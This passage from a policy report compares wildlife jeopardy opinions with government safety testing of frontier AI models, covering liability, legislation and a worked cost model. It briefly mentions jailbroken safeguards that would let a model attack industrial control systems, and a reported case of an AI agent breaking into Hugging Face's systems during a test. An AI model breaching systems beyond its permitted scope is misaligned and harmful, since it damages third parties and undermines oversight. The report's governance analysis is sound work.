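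Most proposals for AI review borrow from other fields. *Certified Safe* (2024) considers a scheme that would require developers to get approval before developing or deploying a frontier model. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug" (Just Security, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). Approval of that kind is a mandate. No published proposal seems to start from the jeopardy opinion, so the comparison below is this report's own analysis.

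### The parts of a jeopardy opinion, applied to AI

A jeopardy finding depends on a defined threshold of harm, and AI legislation has begun to define comparable ones. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the July bill text from Representative Lori Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. State laws also specify a single incident, but an earlier federal draft did not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Thousands of small frauds that together cost $1 billion might therefore count under the earlier draft but not under the other definitions.

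Nobody yet has a reliable way to convert a test score into the probability of such a disaster. Kimi K3 typically got about halfway through a simulated attack on a company, but the chance of $1 billion in damage also depends on who uses the model and how well the victims defend themselves. Just Security argues that hacking is the easiest danger to measure, because a model either exploits a real software flaw or fails to. This supports a threshold based on what a model can do, but not yet one based on how much harm it will cause. The threshold in the June executive order is classified, so developers can't plan for it and outsiders can't check how officials apply it.

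A duty to consult before release would have to come from Congress. The June order only lets developers volunteer up to 30 days' access. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered three statutes the president might use to demand more and thought none was a sound basis. The strongest candidate, the Defense Production Act, lets the government gather information from industry, mainly to find weak points in supply chains. A new duty would also need a deadline for the government. A formal wildlife consultation normally takes up to 135 days, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with UK AISI in spring 2026 and launched GPT-5.6 in early July.

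A jeopardy opinion normally names a reasonable and prudent alternative, but AI testers leave the remedy to the developer. When UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, nobody was required to say what would have made a release acceptable. Testers could instead name an alternative, such as a launch limited to vetted customers, a filter that testers have failed to break in 100 hours or, for an open-weight model, training data without the dangerous material. This would limit *C*, the cost of following the finding, and make it easier to tell later whether the developer had followed it. The testers would need the developer's help, because they know less about how each change would affect the product.

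AI developers have no equivalent of the incidental take statement, and a liability shield would be worth little to them today because they face much less liability. Killing a protected whale is an offence in itself, but releasing a model that a criminal later misuses usually isn't. Legislators would therefore have to create liability before they could offer protection from it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of an OpenAI blueprint, argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, is what would give the blueprint's other obligations consequences. The blueprint covers such liability in a single principle.

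A shield could also protect a dangerous model if the test was poor. To reduce that risk, the shield could cover only the dangers that the testers examined, just as a take statement covers only a stated amount of harm. It could also lapse when someone finds a serious new weakness.

Courts give a biological opinion much of its force, but they would have little reason to review a CAISI report, since ignoring one has no legal consequence. If Congress attached consequences, developers would need a way to challenge mistaken findings, and the public would need a way to challenge lenient ones. Confidential tests would make both difficult. The First Amendment would be a further obstacle to a power to block releases. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that restricting access to a model or the release of an open one would be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication that American courts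 rarely allow.

Any binding scheme would probably include an exemption for national security, if only because the armed forces use these models. The Gulf drilling case, in which a committee exempted a whole industry within weeks, shows the danger of a loosely written exemption. An AI exemption would do less damage to the scheme if it covered one model for a limited time and if officials had to publish their reasons and order other precautions.

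### Existing laws that could give a finding force

Some state laws, summarised in Tam's *United States*, already cover part of this. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028. None of these laws requires a developer to obey CAISI, but SB 53 does require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework commits the company to fixing serious weaknesses before launch, a government test that finds one becomes evidence of a breach.

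Developers write their own frameworks, so they can avoid this risk by promising little. Regulators could ask developers to state in their frameworks how they will handle findings from government testers. The Illinois auditors could then check whether developers kept those commitments, a follow-up that coroners' reports lack. The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

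The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, although the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the duty depends on how "serious incident" is defined. Article 90, which is much closer to a jeopardy opinion, lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk. The alert is not binding, but the Commission can respond by evaluating the model and, if the evaluation raises serious concerns, requiring the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine. American companies that sell their models in Europe therefore already have a legal reason to care about some advisory findings.

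Negligence law could give a finding force in any American state. A court asks whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable precautions. A developer that has received a detailed report of a weakness would struggle to argue that its misuse was unforeseeable, and a victim's lawyers may be able to obtain the report even if the testers never published it. The victim would still have to show that the weakness caused the harm and that a criminal's own decision does not excuse the developer. Two bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make such cases easier by letting people sue over hacking by AI agents.

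Governments could also refuse to buy a model whose developer ignored a finding. The Institute for Security and Technology cautions that such a condition would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to assess every frontier release. Even then, a large developer may prefer to lose the sale, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

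The heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure staff fix the problems found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the Accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

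If a board committee treated the findings of a UK AISI report as problems it had to fix, they would reach people with authority over the whole company. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company could choose a lenient one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who formerly led responsible AI strategy at Meta, doubts that outside testers can change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

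The Accord may still gain some legal weight. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If a company publicly promises to fix what its auditor finds and then doesn't, an attorney general has the start of a deception case.

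Congress has several stronger proposals before it, and none is law. The table shows their position in early December 2026.

| Bill | Status | Who would test or report | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, revised in November | Licensed private verifiers | Suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release |
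| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Private verifiers | Refuse the approval that every covered release would need |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Developers, by reporting incidents | Order a slowdown or shutdown |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider SAFE the strongest of the first three bills. It would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The bill therefore contains a threshold, a duty to submit to testing and a source of liability, which are three of the things AI findings now lack.

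Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump has resisted binding rules, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring expect divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The bills do not necessarily make developers more cooperative, because *q*, the chance of later compulsion, includes only the chance that refusal adds. Ball and Frazier argued in May that a voluntary framework was the most likely way to avoid a mandatory one. But if the new Congress is going to legislate whatever any one company does, a company now gains little by cooperating. Developers have more reason to cooperate while legislators are undecided, or while one notorious refusal could make the final law harsher.

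### A worked example: the same finding, a repair and a delay

In an invented example, government testers find that a new model's safeguards fail against a simple jailbreak, and that the model can then attack industrial control systems. They publish a general description and recommend retraining the filter and delaying the public release for 60 days while operators of those systems patch their software.

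The repair would cost $1 million. The model would earn $5 million a day, but the developer would recover half of that after a delay, so waiting would cost the developer $2.5 million a day, or $150 million in all. The testers estimate that the repair would reduce the chance of an attack causing $1 billion in damage to other people by five percentage points, and that the delay would reduce it by a further 15 points.

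The developer's legal exposure depends on whether victims could recover their losses. Suppose they have a 10% chance under ordinary negligence law, and an 80% chance under a statute that makes a developer liable if it releases a model against a finding. For the delay, the statute gives

$$pL = 0.15 \times 0.8 \times \$1{,}000\text{ million} = \$120\text{ million}$$

| $ million | Repair | 60-day delay |
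|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the finding (*C*) | 1 | 150 |
| Developer's own gain from avoiding harm (*B*) | 5 | 20 |
| Reputation lost by refusing (*R*) | 1 | 15 |
| Threat of later compulsion (*qM*) | 1 | 20 |
| **Total reasons to comply, no legal backing** | **7** | **55** |
| Total with negligence law | 12 | 70 |
| Total with the liability statute | 47 | 175 |

The developer makes the repair in every case. It waits 60 days only under the statute, when the total of $175 million exceeds the $150 million cost of waiting. An observer would conclude that expert advice is enough from the repair alone, or that nothing works without a law from the delay alone.

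If a shorter delay brought the same benefits, the developer would accept one of up to 22 days (55 divided by 2.5) without any legal backing. That is close to the two or three weeks that Ball and Frazier suggest for voluntary testing. Advice alone may therefore be enough to secure brief delays, though shorter delays would probably bring smaller benefits.

Moderate fines would not be enough to secure the longer delay. In its July form, the FRONTIER Act would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If that rate applied to releasing the model early, 60 days would add $60 million to the $55 million, for a total of $115 million, and the developer would still launch on time and pay. The AI Kill Switch Act would set a penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.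 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). No developer earning $5 million a day would pay that, but such an order is a mandate, not legal backing for advice.

A liability shield would give the developer a further reason to wait. If a 5% chance of the attack remained after the delay, the shield would be worth $40 million at the same 80% recovery rate, raising the total to $215 million. The victims would bear that risk instead, which is a reason to pair the shield with insurance or public compensation.

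A calculation like this can also underestimate how much a developer fears its own model. Dario Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. No law required the delay, and Amodei did not attribute it to a government finding. Anthropic lost time in a competitive market, so *B* may sometimes be large enough to justify weeks of delay. But Anthropic chose this delay, and a government may want one where the company sees less danger.

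### Where the comparison with whales and aircraft breaks down

AI testers need the developer's cooperation to study an unreleased closed model, whereas accident investigators can examine a wreck themselves and biologists can count the fish in a river without relying on the dam's owner. Testers also learn much more if they can see how the model's safeguards work. A developer that dislikes their findings can deny them access to its next model. If findings had legal backing but access stayed voluntary, developers would have more reason to do this, because an adverse finding would have more serious consequences for them. A duty to provide access therefore has to come before, or together with, any penalty for ignoring the findings.

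The SAFE draft and Amodei's own proposals would place evaluators inside the companies, where they could watch a model during training but might also grow close to the people they assess. Bogen co-wrote a September paper warning of such capture. The risk also depends on who pays the evaluators. The wildlife record raises another concern. If an adverse finding can cost a developer $150 million, the developer will fight it, and an agency as small as CAISI may hesitate to make one. Congress could require a written conclusion on every model by a fixed date, so that the agency could not avoid conflict by staying silent.

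Legal definitions are also harder to settle for AI than for fish. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July FRONTIER Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company that learns to train equally capable models with less computing could fall outside it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The bill might not have applied to that breach, because the agent ran on an unreleased model and the breach began during a test.

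Competition makes waiting more expensive for AI developers, which it doesn't do for most dam operators. In the worked example, a rival that launched during the 60 days and permanently took customers worth $100 million would raise *C* to $250 million, which is more than the developer would lose by refusing, even with the shield. A compulsory slow zone avoids this problem because every ship in it loses time. An AI finding about one company's model delays only that company, unless the same threshold applies to its rivals and the agency tests them equally fast. American and European law can't delay a release in China, although either could restrict the model's use in its own market.

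A company can repair or withdraw a hosted model after launch, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither. The rule against irreversible commitments during a wildlife consultation is a useful precedent. A similar rule for AI would let a developer continue testing, or serve a few customers from its own computers, but not publish the weights until the consultation ended. It would burden open-weight developers most, including small companies and universities, so it should apply only to models above a high capability threshold.

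### Advice or orders

The best argument for keeping AI findings advisory comes from the 2025 repairs, when OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers unusually close access. A company might share less with testers who could use the information to stop its launch. This is plausible, but there is no good comparison to prove it, as is also true for accident investigators. Advice is also faster than an order, because a developer can begin a repair the day it receives a report, while an order needs a record that will withstand a court challenge.

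Measurement is the more serious difficulty. If OpenAI had needed UK AISI's approval to release GPT-5.5, the configuration problem that prevented a final check could have held up a product worth millions of dollars a day. Legislators might also write today's tests into law, so that developers keep optimising for them after the tests have stopped measuring anything important. Just Security notes that a model's behaviour depends on how people fine-tune it and what they connect it to, so a test before release can miss dangers that appear later.

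The case for binding findings is that advice works only if the developer is willing to take it. Just Security objects that a voluntary scheme cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound", such as a reckless company or one that changes its mind about cooperating. Informal pressure has partly made up for this, but it lacks the published standards and right of appeal that a statute could provide.

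A statute may not make dangerous releases easier to stop, because it can replace a vague but frightening threat with a precise and weak one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

Repairs and delays respond to different pressures, so the law can treat them differently. Findings about repairable weaknesses in hosted models could stay advisory, with guaranteed access for the testers, a short deadline for the developer's reply and a second test to check the repair. Recommendations to delay a release would need more force, because developers have the most reason to refuse them. The law could let a regulator hold a release for, say, 30 days when a model crosses a published threshold for hacking ability or when its developer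 plans to release the weights. The hold would lapse unless the regulator persuaded a court to extend it, so a mistaken finding would delay the release by weeks rather than block it permanently.

Cyber capabilities are the most practical subject for the first advisory findings, because the tests for them are the most advanced. Even so, the regulator would need to publish how often its tests wrongly flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Biological dangers may be worse, but testers cannot safely check whether a model's instructions would produce a working weapon. For now, findings about biological dangers would have to rest more on expert judgement, which is easier to defend as advice than as the basis for an order.
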